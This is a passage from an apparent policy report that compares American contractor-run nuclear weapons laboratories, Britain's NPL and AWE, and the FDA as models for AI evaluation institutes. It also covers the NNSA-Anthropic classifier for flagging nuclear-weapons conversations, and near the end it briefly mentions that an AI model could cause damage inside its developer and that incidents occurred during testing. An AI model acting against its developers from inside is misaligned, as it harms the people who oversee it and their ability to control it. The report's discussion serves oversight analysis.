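After ministers sold BRE, it had to earn its income from the manufacturers whose products it tested. The United States has long used a different arrangement, called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO), for its most sensitive science. The government owns the laboratory and decides what it should work on, while a contractor employs the scientists and runs the laboratory.

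The model began with the atomic bomb project. At Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1943, the government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the University of California supplied the employees and managers, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*. The university later ran a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, which the government opened in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos. Sandia, also in New Mexico, engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to run it in 1949, and AT&T did so until 1993 without taking a profit. All three laboratories now belong to the Department of Energy, which took them over after Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

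### Why the scientists work for somebody else

During the war, officials thought federal rules were too rigid for the government to attract and keep good scientists, and many still think so. Gallo's Congressional Research Service study, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), explains that many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors' employees. Twelve federal agencies now sponsor 41 of these contractor-run centres, which spent more than $31 billion of federal research money in 2024.

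The centres also have to stay out of the ordinary market. MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2025) gives this as the second reason for the model, since commercial conflicts of interest could distort a centre's advice. MITRE is a non-profit that runs several centres, so it has an interest in praising them, but federal rules impose the same restriction. A centre gets access to secret government data and companies' confidential information, and in return may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

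An agency can sign a contract for up to five years and renew it repeatedly, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. A change of contractor usually has little effect on the scientists. When Honeywell replaced Lockheed Martin at Sandia in 2017, nearly all the staff kept their jobs. A weapons engineer can therefore work on one problem for forty years under several employers.

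Contractors have limited freedom to set pay because the Department of Energy reimburses their payroll and reviews their salaries. A laboratory can compete with a university or an aerospace firm on pay but would struggle to match an AI company.

### Judging weapons that nobody may explode

The best evidence for the model is what the three weapons laboratories did after the United States stopped nuclear testing, their main method of checking their work. The country had exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices, the last on 23 September 1992. The weapons stayed in service and kept getting older. In a modern two-stage warhead, conventional explosives squeeze a shell of plutonium, called a pit, until it explodes, and the energy from that explosion sets off the second stage. As the plutonium ages, each atom that decays knocks others out of place and leaves helium behind. The laboratories had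 to find out, without setting one off, whether a thirty-year-old pit would still work.

Their answer is the Stockpile Stewardship Program. Every year, staff pick weapons at random, dismantle them and test the parts in a laboratory or on a flight without the nuclear explosive. Other experiments study the physics. An X-ray machine at Los Alamos photographs mock weapons as they collapse. In tunnels in Nevada, scientists compress real plutonium in amounts and shapes that cannot sustain a chain reaction. At Livermore, 192 lasers heat tiny capsules of fuel until the atoms fuse, and in December 2022 a capsule released more energy than the lasers had delivered to it.

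The laboratories use simulation to estimate what these results mean for a whole weapon. Programmers write a code that models the explosion and check it against the records of old underground tests of that weapon. Then they run it again with the measured properties of aged materials. One weakness is that a code adjusted to match the old tests might match them for the wrong reasons, and its predictions would become wrong only when the weapon had changed enough for those reasons to matter.

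#### Margins and uncertainties

Los Alamos and Livermore therefore try to measure how wrong they could be. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes their method, which the laboratories call "quantification of margins and uncertainties". For each factor critical to the explosion, they estimate the margin before the weapon would fail and the uncertainty in that estimate. The margin has to be comfortably larger than the uncertainty.

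Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first stage must release at least 100 units of energy to set off the second, and the codes predict 130. If the uncertainty is 12, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 30/12 = 2.5, and the laboratory can be confident. Suppose ageing then lowers the prediction to 124, and the uncertainty doubles to 24 because the weapon's condition is now further from any that was tested. The margin is now 24 and the ratio is 24/24 = 1. The best estimate is still that the weapon works, but the laboratory can no longer vouch for it.

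Most of the change in this example came from the uncertainty, which is also the number scientists most easily get wrong. A team that trusts its own code too much will underestimate the uncertainty, and its further calculations are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

#### Rivals with different codes

The United States keeps two nuclear weapons design laboratories mainly so that each can check the other's work. Los Alamos and Livermore use different codes and different mathematical descriptions of how plutonium behaves under pressure. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), an outside review, found that the laboratories tend to trust a result when both teams reach it separately. When the results differ, the teams look for the cause and usually improve their models. Since 2008, either director has been able to ask a team at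 the other laboratory to assess the weapons of the director's own laboratory. The team uses its own methods and reports directly to that director.

The law also requires "red teams" with members from all three laboratories to challenge each assessment. In 2007 members could interview employees without telling management first, and some were retired and had no careers to protect. But the teams had no budget for experiments and could only question the people who had done the work.

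The Academies' committee judged this peer review healthy but was much more worried about design skills. The laboratories had held no full design competition since 1992. They did compete over a proposed replacement warhead in the 2000s, but the teams could not criticise each other's ideas before presenting them to the officials choosing between them, and the contest left deep resentments. The committee also reported observers' warning that the two laboratories were sharing more codes and staff, which could make them less independent and their agreement less meaningful.

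The British and American AI institutes face the same choice. They can save time by sharing tests and assessing a model jointly, as they did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. But two institutes that use the same questions and software will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence that a result is correct. Separate evaluations would cost more and would sometimes produce an embarrassing disagreement, but the disagreement would help reveal mistakes.

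### The directors' letters

Each year the directors of the three laboratories give the government a written assessment of the nuclear weapons. President Clinton began the practice in 1995, when he announced his support for a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and Congress later made the assessments a legal requirement. Each director must state whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve any problem and summarise the red teams' findings.

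Under the current statute, as Counsel Stack publishes it, the letters are due by 1 December. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense may add comments, but must send the letters to the president "without change" by 1 February. The president must forward them to Congress by 15 March. If he does not, the directors must brief the congressional defence committees by the end of March. The commander of American nuclear forces, who might have to use the weapons, writes a similar letter.

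A 1997 law, now in the U.S. Code as *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability*, also protects the directors who write the letters. It bars anyone from stopping a director from giving the president or Congress professional views on the stockpile, or from taking action against a director for doing so. Allen Astin had no such protection at the Bureau of Standards in 1953, and the head of CAISSI has none now. A law requiring that official to write an annual letter that no secretary could edit would cost very little.

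The protection is weaker than it looks. The contractor employs the director, and the department that pays the contractor has a say in the appointment. If a director left after writing an awkward letter, it would be hard to prove that the letter was the reason. The laboratories also receive billions of dollars a year to look after weapons without testing them, which gives the directors a reason to report that the programme works and a reason to find problems that only a new machine can solve. The department evidently knows about the second incentive, since the GAO found that the department had instructed the laboratories not to use the technical reports behind the letters to lobby for new facilities.

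The directors have sometimes told governments things they did not want to hear. In October 1999, when the Senate considered the test ban treaty Clinton had negotiated, the directors would not guarantee that stewardship would succeed in the long run. Opponents used this testimony against the treaty, and the Senate rejected the treaty. The evidence from 2010 is more ambiguous. *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* (Kramer, 2010) reported that the three serving directors supported the Obama administration's policy of reusing old warhead parts wherever possible, although ten of their predecessors had voiced concerns. The serving directors had newer classified data, but their predecessors no longer had jobs to protect.

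Outsiders can rarely judge such disagreements because the letters are classified. Mason (2021), writing as director of Los Alamos, recalled in *The state of the nuclear stockpile* that several early letters were unclassified and only a few pages long. The statute now requires the letters to go to the president and Congress only in classified form.

A letter can settle whether the arsenal needs a nuclear test, but a president may want one for other reasons. In autumn 2025 President Trump told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department does the testing, and that later statements by senior officials did not clarify the order. The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, then said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion.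 Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same, and that testing would help them catch up with what the United States already knows.

### What outside reviewers found

The government sometimes asks scientists from outside the laboratories to check their work. The best-known group is JASON, made up mostly of academic scientists with security clearances. In 2006 JASON concluded that most types of first stage had minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. After 2010 the laboratories began to see some effects of ageing, and in 2021 they started a ten-year research plan. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a review of the first half of that plan, found gradual changes in the metal that do not cast doubt on present performance.

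This is good news for stewardship but awkward for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that manages the weapons. The NNSA is building a plant in South Carolina to make new pits, and its latest budget request gave a placeholder cost of $25 billion (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*). The plant is less urgent if pits age slowly, but JASON's review does not show that it is a waste, because JASON still recommended the ability to make new pits in case of problems that nobody has found yet.

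The NNSA released an unclassified summary of the review in August 2026, five months after JASON finished, and withheld the rest. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), it had tried to withhold even the summary. The Union has campaigned against the new plant, but that does not justify keeping an unclassified document of a few pages secret. The full review may well contain real weapons secrets, but an agency that has already decided to build something is badly placed to choose which parts of the evidence the public sees.

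JASON also warned about statistical studies of old test data, because those tests were not designed to reveal the effects of age. It wanted outsiders to review such studies rigorously before anyone used them for important decisions. AI evaluators often face the same problem when they look for trends in benchmark scores that others collected for different purposes.

Only a nuclear explosive test could prove that stewardship has worked, and the programme exists to avoid such tests. The evidence that it has worked is that rival teams and cleared outsiders have reached similar conclusions for thirty years. The expertise is harder to keep. In 2015 the Academies' committee expected the number of staff with hands-on experience of designing and testing nuclear weapons to reach zero within about a decade. Long contracts can keep experts until they retire, but they do not give the next generation the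 same experience.

### What the contractors got wrong

The same arrangement has produced some of the worst oversight failures in American government. Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made the plutonium cores for most American warheads from the 1950s. Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, when the aerospace company Rockwell took over. Fires in 1957 and 1969 released plutonium, and drums of contaminated oil leaked into soil that the wind spread. The neighbours learned little about this because the plant was secret and the federal government, which owned it, also regulated it.

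In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, which belonged to another part of the federal government. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The Energy Department had been paying the company bonuses for good performance. The clean-up took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion. In 2016 the two companies settled with the plant's neighbours for $375 million, but the government had to reimburse them under an old promise to cover its contractors' nuclear liabilities, so taxpayers bore nearly all of the cost.

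The raid also ended large-scale pit production. Los Alamos made 31 pits between 2007 and 2011, and Congress's current target is 80 a year. The failure of oversight in the 1980s is therefore part of the reason for the expensive new plant.

The best-known failures at Los Alamos concerned security. In 1999 the government accused a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee, of mishandling nuclear secrets, amid suspicions that he had spied for China. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one of 59 charges, and the judge apologised to him. In 2000 two hard drives with secret data went missing and turned up behind a photocopier. In 2004 the laboratory reported more missing disks, and a student partly lost her sight in a laser accident. The director stopped work, and Gallo puts the cost of the seven-month closure at $370 million. Investigators later concluded that the disks had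 never existed and that the inventory contained a mistake.

Because of these failures, the University of California lost its sole control of Los Alamos. In 2006 the department gave the contract to a consortium of the university and several companies, led by the engineering firm Bechtel, and raised the maximum yearly fee from under $10 million to more than $70 million. Officials hoped that a company with money at stake would manage better. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store, which closed for nearly three years. Workers at the laboratory had packed the drum with the wrong kind of cat litter, an absorbent that reacted with the waste. The department declined to extend the contract, and another consortium took over in 2018.

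#### A relationship without trust

After each failure, the department usually added rules. Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015), a commission ordered by Congress, visited all 17 of the department's laboratories to find out whether this was working. They explained that the government is supposed to decide what the laboratories do and let the contractors decide how. In practice, neither side trusted the other. Laboratories hid some of their contacts with Congress, reported problems late and started new programmes quietly. The department responded by dictating details of the work, setting too many milestones and splitting funding into small pots. Glauthier told Congress that the relationship was "broken", according to *Making the National Labs More Effective* (Conover, 2016).

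The commissioners wanted the department to give the laboratories more freedom so that they would be more candid with it. Each laboratory would agree an annual plan of under ten pages and then carry it out without asking permission at each step. The department would give more independence to laboratories that performed well and supervise the others more closely. The commissioners also wanted to replace performance fees with fixed ones, which makes sense after Rocky Flats, where bonuses had rewarded a contractor that was breaking the law.

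POGO's *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* rejected the diagnosis. POGO, a group that campaigns against waste and corruption in government, argued that the recommendations were unlikely to improve the most troubled laboratories. The two views can be reconciled because the laboratories differ. Most of the 17 do not work on weapons, and a physics laboratory that hides a new research programme does little harm, so excessive supervision there is mostly waste. The commissioners found that trust varied, and that some of the science laboratories got on much better with the department than they had a decade earlier. POGO's objection applies to the weapons sites, where a problem that a contractor hides can contaminate a suburb.

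Ambrose (2016) reported in *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* that the department largely agreed with the commission. This agreement gives limited reason for optimism, because the commissioners had counted more than 50 earlier reviews that made similar criticisms without bringing about thorough change.

One reason is probably that the department has never had enough staff who understand the work. Under federal rules, an agency may set up a centre only if it has the expertise to review the centre's performance. But the commission found that too few headquarters officials had spent time at the laboratories, and that the department did little to train them. Britain's housing ministry had the same weakness when it relied on BRE.

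### Britain takes two laboratories back

Britain tried the American model in the 1990s and later abandoned it at two of its most important laboratories. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in west London, founded in 1900, is Britain's counterpart to NIST. In 1995 the government hired Serco, a company that runs public services, to operate NPL, and Serco held the contract for 19 years. NPL's measurement work kept its reputation, which suggests that a contractor can run a neutral standards laboratory.

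Construction went worse. In 1998 the government hired a company owned by Serco and the builder John Laing to build and maintain new laboratories. The company could not make some of them meet the demanding temperature specifications. The government ended the contract in 2004 and paid £75 million for the unfinished project, while the private parties lost more than £100 million.

The UK government let Serco's contract to run the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) lapse and took the laboratory back on 1 January 2015. Ministers wanted closer ties with universities and chose Strathclyde and Surrey as partners. They did not present the change as a punishment for Serco. A contractor that expects to bid against others in a few years has limited reason to invest in research that may pay off in twenty years.

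The government took back management of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's nuclear warheads in Berkshire, because of delays and rising costs. A consortium of companies had taken over its management in 1993. A second consortium, which included Lockheed Martin and Serco, replaced it in 2000 on a contract that the Ministry of Defence later extended to 25 years. A contract that long should have produced the long-term commitment that the model promises, but in January 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that a new building for assembling warheads was more than six years late and that its cost had risen from £734 million to £1.8 billion. The contract left most of the risk with the ministry, so the companies lost little when the cost rose.

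That November, the ministry announced that it would end the contract early, and it took ownership of AWE on 1 July 2021. It said the change would simplify the relationship and give it more control over the nuclear deterrent. AWE's projects remained expensive, as should have been expected, since the buildings and most of the managers were the same.

Neither laboratory went back into the civil service. Both are government-owned companies that employ their own scientists. The Office for Nuclear Regulation made a similar move when it left HSE. An AI institute that only wants freedom over pay and hiring could therefore get much of it by becoming a government-owned company, without a contractor's fee or a contractor's interests. But the government would lose the power to replace the management by holding a competition. The American record suggests that this power is worth something, though a change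 of contractor at Los Alamos did not prevent another accident.

### Nuclear secrets and AI models

American weapons laboratories already test AI. The law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, which makes nuclear weapons an unusual subject for an AI company. The company's own testers generally cannot know whether a model's answer about a warhead is right, and asking other people could be a crime, so someone with a security clearance has to judge the answers.

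The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a classified setting in April 2024. The two organizations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that was safe to share, and Anthropic used it to write several hundred artificial questions for training and testing. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 percent of the questions about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones.

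The result is promising, but the test was small. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 150 harmless questions could still have a true error rate as high as 2 percent (statisticians estimate the upper limit as roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). On a service with millions of conversations a day, a 2 percent error rate would mean tens of thousands of false alarms. Only use on real conversations could show the true rate, and Anthropic did use the classifier on some of its traffic.

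The laboratories work with developers on other subjects too. In 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how well AI could help people with tasks in a biology laboratory. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to run its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. The Energy Department and ten of its laboratories also belong to TRAINS, the federal group that advises CAISI on testing.

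#### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump gave the department the additional job of promoting AI in science. His Genesis Mission is meant to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting the laboratories' supercomputers and data to AI models. Two dozen organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed agreements to take part that December. NIST joined in August 2026 through its AI centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

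The mission gives the laboratories' staff experience with the newest models, which any evaluator needs. It also makes the department a partner and customer of the companies it might one day have to judge, and gives it a presidential target that depends on their success.

#### Should the department test the most advanced models?

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to go through an Energy Department testing programme before release, and to hand over their models' code and other internal details on request. A company that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill. More recently, some House members have discussed moving CAISI to the department, Transformer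 reported.

The department has strong practical arguments. It has cleared staff, buildings designed to protect secrets from foreign spies, and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. A developer might reasonably hesitate to send its model's weights to a small office at NIST, but Los Alamos already guards more dangerous things. The laboratories also have three decades of experience assessing nuclear weapons without detonating them. AI evaluators face a similar constraint, because they cannot let a model build a weapon to see whether it could.

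The laboratories' methods would transfer to AI evaluation less well than their buildings. Weapons scientists can check their codes against the records of more than a thousand explosions, and plutonium obeys the same physics in every warhead. AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes for calibrating their tests, and a new model may differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody predicted. Most of the risks that CAISSI studies, such as cyber attacks, also have little to do with nuclear physics, although Livermore and Sandia have cyber specialists.

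Secrecy could be the larger drawback. CAISSI's influence depends partly on outsiders being able to check its methods, and the weapons laboratories developed a culture of publishing nothing by default. The NNSA took five months to release an unclassified summary about plutonium. Developers would get usable findings, but customers, foreign governments and academics would see fewer of them. The conflict of interest would also be at least as bad as the one critics see at the Commerce Department, since the Genesis Mission is the Energy Department's own project.

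Dividing the work by subject would avoid some of these problems. The Department of Energy would keep nuclear questions, where only its staff can grade the answers, and CAISI would keep the rest and publish its methods. The current arrangement is already close to this, but it rests on agreements that an administration can drop.

CAISI could use the contractor model while staying within NIST. According to Gallo, NIST sponsors one contractor-run centre, which works on cybersecurity. A similar centre for AI evaluation could hire outside federal pay scales. Its staff would not be federal employees, so the White House could not remove them as it removed Collin Burns after four days, though it could still put pressure on the contractor by threatening the contract. Finding a contractor would be difficult because federal rules require such a centre to be free of conflicts of interest, and many of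 the organisations that know most about advanced AI build it, invest in it or take money from its developers.

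## The FDA: a chemistry laboratory that became a regulator

The weapons laboratories have advised governments for about eighty years without becoming regulators. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also began as a government laboratory, but it now decides which new medicines can go on sale in the United States. It grew out of the Agriculture Department's chemists, who had analysed soils, fertilisers and foods since 1862 and had no power over manufacturers. Congress gave their successors new powers in 1906, 1938 and 1962, and by 2024 the FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion.

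### Preservatives for dinner

Harvey Wiley, a chemistry professor from Indiana, became the department's chief chemist in 1883. According to the FDA, his staff published a ten-part study of adulterated foods, including milk, lard and coffee, between 1887 and 1902. The chemists therefore knew in detail how manufacturers cheated. Congress debated food and drug bills for nearly two decades without passing a general law.

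In 1902 Congress paid for an investigation into which preservatives, if any, manufacturers should use. That December, Wiley began feeding preservatives to volunteers, as the FDA historian Junod (2002) described in *The Poison Squad Revisited*. Teams of twelve young men, many of them chemists, agreed to eat only what the study provided and to have their bodily waste analyzed. Over several years they swallowed large doses of borax, formaldehyde, salicylic acid, sodium benzoate and other substances.

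This was weak evidence even for its time. The groups were small, and the doses were much larger than anyone would get from ordinary food. Some preservatives made the men ill for a while, but as a group they finished in fine health, perhaps because they were eating regular, nutritious meals. Ira Remsen, a chemist at Johns Hopkins University, later led attempts to repeat the experiments and questioned some of Wiley's conclusions. Wiley came to think the problem was the total amount people ate, because preservatives were in many foods and nobody could control the combined dose.

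The public was fascinated anyway. Newspapers called the volunteers the "Poison Squad", and reporters who could not get interviews questioned the cook through a basement window. More than a hundred organisations backed Wiley's bill, including women's clubs and the American Medical Association. Early in 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers with its account of Chicago's meatpacking plants, and in June President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drugs Act.

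The Act banned interstate trade in adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs. Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry could test products already on sale and ask the courts to seize them or punish the sellers, but it could not stop anyone from selling a new one. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (Junod, 2018) explains that Wiley expected his chemists to identify violations and explain them to the offenders, who would then correct them.

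Manufacturers complained to Roosevelt about Wiley's campaign against preservatives, and in 1908 the president appointed Remsen to lead a board that could review the chemists' findings. The board cleared the preservative sodium benzoate the following year. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only if the government could prove that the seller intended to defraud, so a seller who seemed to believe in a useless remedy could escape the ban. Wiley resigned that year and went to run a laboratory for the magazine *Good Housekeeping*.

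### A raspberry-flavoured poison

By the early 1930s the agency, which had taken its present name in 1930, wanted a stronger law. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, lists the changes it sought, including a ban on false therapeutic claims, control of advertising and a clear right to inspect factories. Its staff collected dangerous or worthless products that were legal to sell and put them in an exhibition, which a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". A bill to replace the 1906 Act was stuck in Congress for five years.

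In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, which is used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. The law did not require a toxicity test. In September the company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", which killed 105 people according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). Many of the victims were children with sore throats, who died of kidney failure after one to three weeks of severe pain.

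The FDA assigned almost its whole field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the medicine. They read thousands of sales slips and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities jailed him. In South Carolina, an inspector found a bottle on a dead man's grave, where his family had left it by custom. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

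The FDA could legally seize the drug only because of its name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not, so the FDA could charge Massengill with misbranding. If the company had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, called the charge "technical and trivial" and used the case to press for a law requiring that medicines be safe.

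President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. After the poisonings, Congress had added a section requiring companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the company could sell the drug.

### A refusal in Washington

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in several countries were already giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. As a student she had worked in the laboratory that studied the Massengill poisonings. She judged the safety evidence inadequate and declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. The company kept sending material,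 but she still found the evidence insufficient. When she read that some British patients had suffered nerve damage after taking the drug, she also asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States escaped most of the harm, but some babies there were affected because Richardson-Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients, a practice the 1938 Act hardly restricted.

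Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years investigating the drug industry, mainly over its prices, and his bill was in trouble. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. Congress passed a revised bill in October without Kefauver's main price measures. The new law required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and barred them from selling it until the FDA had actively approved it. It also gave the agency more control over trials on patients.

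The rule on effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Congress responded to a safety disaster partly by passing a measure its sponsors already wanted. But the rule proved valuable. The FDA commissioned a review of the drugs it had cleared since 1938 and found that about 1,050 of some 3,400 products did not work for the uses their makers claimed.

### Reputation or crisis

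Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has the best-known explanation of how the FDA became so powerful. The page for his 2001 book, *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, on the bookseller Powell's website summarises his general theory. Middle-level officials, who usually stay much longer than their political bosses, build a reputation for doing something useful that nobody else does. If several groups with little else in common value that service, politicians tend to give the agency what it asks for, because overruling it would offend all of them. An agency with only one group of supporters, such as the industry it oversees, has much less freedom because upsetting that group could lose it all its support.

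Wiley fits this argument well. Women's clubs, doctors and state officials wanted different things from a food and drug law, but all relied on his chemists' findings. Carpenter later extended the argument to the FDA's control of medicines. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he calls Kelsey's refusal the "most vivid event" in building the agency's reputation with the public. According to Princeton University Press' *Reputation and Power*, he also thinks reputation limits what the FDA can do. Protecting its reputation can make the agency too cautious, because an official who approves a dangerous drug will face angry families, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it would have helped them.

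Clayton Coppin and Jack High argue in *The Politics of Purity* (University of Michigan Press) that Wiley was secretly allied with firms that stood to gain from regulation, and that he wanted the law partly to build up his bureau. This is compatible with Carpenter's theory, since firms can be one of an agency's audiences. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap found that consumers' worries, business interests, and the combined efforts of journalists and officials contributed to the 1906 Act. The groups behind the Act gained less than they had expected because they could not control how the government enforced it.

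A simpler explanation is that disasters produced the powers, and the FDA received them because it already existed. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Carpenter and Gisela Sin, notes that scholars commonly explain regulation this way. The 1938 Act supports this explanation best. The FDA had campaigned for five years with a good exhibition and plenty of evidence, but Congress acted only after the poisonings. Even the requirement to submit safety evidence came from the disaster.

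But earlier drug disasters had not had this effect. Campbell pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, a recently introduced drug, had killed and blinded people, and that others had died of liver damage from a treatment for rheumatic pain. The elixir was harder to ignore because it killed many children within weeks and everyone could trace the deaths to one product. The FDA could also show exactly how the law had nearly prevented it from recovering the poison. A dramatic event probably helps an agency more when the agency can explain what power it lacked.

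An agency that already exists when a disaster happens does not always gain from it. The British Department of Energy lost responsibility for offshore safety after Piper Alpha, and the US government split up its offshore drilling regulator after Deepwater Horizon. Congress gave the FDA more power in 1962, just after the agency had been proved right about thalidomide. Reputation explains this difference better than crisis alone.

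However, Britain had nothing like the FDA at the time of the thalidomide disaster. Ministers set up a committee to review the safety of new drugs in 1963, and Parliament passed a licensing law in 1968. A crisis can therefore lead to a new regulator even where no respected agency already exists. Carpenter's theory is also hard to test, because it is easy to infer a good reputation from an agency's success. The disasters probably largely determined when Congress acted, while the FDA's reputation helped determine who got the powers and how freely they could use them.

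### Fees and deadlines

By the 1980s companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, were complaining that the FDA took too long to review drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. By 2008 its goal was to decide 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and priority ones within six. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

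A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it, so the agency does not earn more by being lenient. The industry's influence comes from negotiating the terms of the fee law, which expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate what the money will pay for and how fast the agency will work. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency could not pay many of its reviewers. Fees covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs in 2008. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites a 2022 estimate that fees paid for 65 percent of the FDA's work, though that figure probably refers only to its drug programme.

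In March 2008 Carpenter and two Harvard colleagues, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker, published a study of the deadlines' effects. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they collected the approval times of all new drug compounds that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004 and found that, after the fee law, approvals began to bunch up in the two months before a deadline. Of the drugs approved in those two months, 14 percent later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. A serious problem meant that the maker withdrew the drug or had to add a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

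The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, senior official Douglas Throckmorton also objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In July Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records also lacked many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected results for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent had a serious problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 others.

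That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, but with so few cases, a handful of disputed warnings can change the size of the effect considerably. It is also unclear whether the rush caused the problems. Reviewers may hold on to the most worrying applications until the last moment, in which case those drugs would have had more problems whatever the deadline. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis with similar results, and suggested that deadlines cut short the discussions at the end of a review.

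Even if Carpenter is right, the deadlines may have been worthwhile. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the fee law had saved at least 140,000 years of life, more than twice their highest estimate of the years lost to unsafe drugs. A better policy might keep the deadlines but make it easier for a reviewer with a specific doubt to get more time, as Kelsey did by declaring applications incomplete.

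### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like system for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license the most powerful models. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the idea in *An FDA for AI?*, which defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed.

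The testing and the veto reinforce each other. A company runs more tests than it otherwise would because it cannot sell the drug without them. Most of its future profits depend on drugs it has yet to submit, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. But Carpenter and Ezell argue that the system relies on features of the drug industry that the AI industry mostly lacks.

A drug is the same molecule in every pill, so regulators can combine evidence from thousands of patients. Developers and their customers can change an AI model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and it is unclear when a changed model becomes a new product that needs approval. Drug companies are also fairly easy to identify, and doctors and insurers help keep unapproved drugs off the market. A company that builds a service on someone else's AI model may lack the information to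 test that model properly, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can modify it.

An AI model could also be dangerous before its release, because thieves could steal it or it could cause damage inside the company, whereas a failed drug usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody. Anthropic's four incidents in 2026 all happened during its own tests. An approval system for AI might therefore need to cover training runs or data centres as well as products, which would be much more intrusive.

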